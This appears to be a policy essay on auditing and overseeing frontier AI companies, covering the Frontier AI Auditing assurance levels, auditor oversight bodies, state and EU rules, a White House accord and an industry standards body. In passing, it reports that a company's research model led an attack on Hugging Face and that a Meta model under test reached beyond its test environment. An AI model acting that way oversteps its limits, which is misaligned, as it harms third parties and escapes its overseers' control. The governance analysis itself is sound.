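In January 2026, 48 researchers proposed a plan for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policy, the law and the best practices in the industry. Several of the researchers work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted the plan, but these researchers also know better than most people what current evaluations miss.

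The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would examine models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how its people make decisions. Records of computing power matter because they might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

Brundage and colleagues insisted on auditing the company as a whole because a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. A company might offer auditors its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally, like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. It might change a safety filter the week after the audit. It might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly.

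To tell readers how much an audit proves, the plan defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | Example of what the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests found no sign that one system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only expert testers can bring out, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
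| 2 | Several months or more | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
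| 4 | Continuous | The company has kept to an agreed restriction, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors test a system from outside, read a limited set of documents and largely take the company's word for the rest. At level 2, they also interview staff in several departments, read internal safety arguments and incident records, sample training logs and test the model with its safeguards removed. At level 3, they may examine anything they consider relevant. Level 4 adds surprise inspections, hardware checks and several audit teams working independently.

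Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators could already do it. They set level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, because a missed problem there could do more damage and an auditor should rely on direct evidence. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026, once companies could share secrets more safely. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, because both depend on methods of tracking computing power that researchers are still developing.

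METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks roughly like level 2, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is narrower. Neither would reliably detect a company that set out to deceive its evaluators, and level 2 isn't designed to do so.

The researchers described their cost figures as very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. Anthropic's planned spending of about $200 million a year on evaluation would pay for up to 200 level 2 audits at the minimum price, far more than the available qualified auditors could carry out.

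### Who would audit the auditors

Under the plan, a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would oversee the auditors. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could take away the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work.

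Such a body could repeat some of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but it would not by itself stop AI companies from choosing lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues proposed standard contract terms to make that harder. They also proposed waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay.

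They also borrowed a useful rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it when reaching a verdict. OpenAI and Anthropic can currently withhold material from their evaluators, who may say so publicly but have no agreed way to account for it in their verdicts.

An audit at any of the four levels ends in a report, which the company's board, its customers or a government would then have to act on.

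### Protecting the checker's job and publishing its reasons

Most people who check AI companies from the inside, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the chair of its board's safety committee, can easily lose their positions.

One solution is to copy the job protections of independent government agencies. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. An AI company could give its head of internal audit or the chair of its safety committee a single term of perhaps five years. It could list the grounds for dismissal, excluding disagreement over a model, and require written reasons and the consent of someone the chief executive doesn't control. This could be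 the trust at Anthropic or a state attorney general at OpenAI.

This protection has limits. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners without alleging any of the listed grounds. The legal argument for allowing this rests on the president's constitutional powers and wouldn't apply to a company's contract with a director, but such a contract still protects the director only if someone is willing to enforce it. Secure tenure also protects a checker who turns out to be incompetent or captured. And it would not have kept OpenAI's directors on the board in 2023, since they already had the legal right to stay.

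A company could also hand certain decisions to an independent body that publishes its reasons. Meta's Oversight Board does this for disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust, must follow its rulings on individual posts, and must respond publicly to its broader recommendations. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date and no clear standard, and it published its reasoning so that readers could judge it for themselves.

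A similar body for AI could rule on whether a company had met its own conditions for releasing a model, and publish its decision with dangerous details removed. If OpenAI's safety committee published even two pages of reasons for each major release, outsiders could begin to see whether it ever disagrees with management.

Speed would be a problem, because the Oversight Board has often taken months to rule on a single post. The board's remit is also narrow. When Meta overhauled its moderation rules in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily. An AI company could likewise let an independent body rule on minor releases and keep the most important decisions for itself.

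### Rules in force in California and Europe

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require the company to hire an auditor. A company that hires one anyway chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor sees. If a company violates its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small for these companies, and the law gives the state no power to halt a release. Illinois will require independent audits, but only from 2028.

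The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires them to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit unit would meet this requirement, but the company may choose another arrangement. Under the code, independent outside evaluators selected by the company should also test the riskiest models, with exceptions.

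Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also request access to the model, ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a company that refuses to comply. Among these rules and plans, only the Act lets a public authority choose the checker, get access and act on the result. But the power to withdraw a model concerns the European market, so it may not cover a research model that a company in California never plans to sell.

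### The White House accord

Six companies promised President Trump a complete set of checks on 29 September 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI, carries the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* described its four layers:

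- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

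As written, this resembles Schuett's proposal, with auditors reporting directly to the board. Keeping the promise would be a considerable change for Meta and Google DeepMind, which scored close to zero on most of these points in the comparison of safety policies.

The two-page accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Each company will therefore choose its own auditor, and what the auditor may see will probably depend on their contract. The auditor can't stop a release. The board committee is supposed to get problems fixed, but nobody outside the company can compel it to act. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

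The accord at first had no deadlines. After meeting with the administration on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

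A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient auditor for a narrow study. OpenAI already counts its November agreements with outside evaluators towards the accord, so the deadline may not change much for the company. The accord will be more useful if the auditors' contracts become public, because outsiders could then compare how much each company lets its auditor see.

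### Bills in Washington

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

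A power to block models would go further than the accord, but the test for using it looks very hard to meet. A government lawyer would have to prove an imminent catastrophe from the kind of evidence that METR, with better access, has found inconclusive. Requiring the court's approval does protect companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the government forced it to suspend two models in June. A lower standard of proof for a short delay and a higher one for a permanent ban would give the company some protection without demanding certainty at the start.

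Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the provision. A broad version could remove state rules such as California's before any federal check had been shown to work. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, another proposal for regulating frontier AI, was law in early December.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

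Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the authority would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety promises and help developers test models before release. The three companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it. They have not decided whether it will test models itself, so it is too early to say what information it would have. Setting benchmarks would not in itself give it the power to stop a release.

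Common benchmarks would still be useful. An agreed definition of adequate monitoring, for example, would give METR or Apollo a standard to check companies against, which would partly answer Cotra's complaint that the companies' safety claims are too vague. The US government's own testing centre may not be able to do this work alone, because people in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise or money.

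The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the industry. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body with US government backing. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were now going ahead without it. Unless the law required membership, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

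Meta opposes any common overseer, public or private, and argues that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He could sign the White House accord without contradicting himself, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor.

Meta's concern about competition is fair, because three of its main rivals would write the standards and choose the person in charge, and they might favour rules that suit their own way of building and selling models. But individual responsibility works poorly when a product harms someone who never bought it. Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful AI company. Meta, too, has disclosed a case in which a model under test reached beyond its test environment.

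Competition law is another difficulty. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

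Companies in many industries agree on testing methods without breaking the law. Agreeing to delay products is much riskier, because customers can argue that competition would have brought them the products sooner. The new authority would therefore face its greatest legal risk if it could do what would make it most useful, which is to tell its members to hold back a dangerous model. US courts have sometimes shielded rules made under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision from antitrust claims. By going ahead without government oversight, the three AI companies may be giving up both that kind of protection and the authority to make a rival comply.
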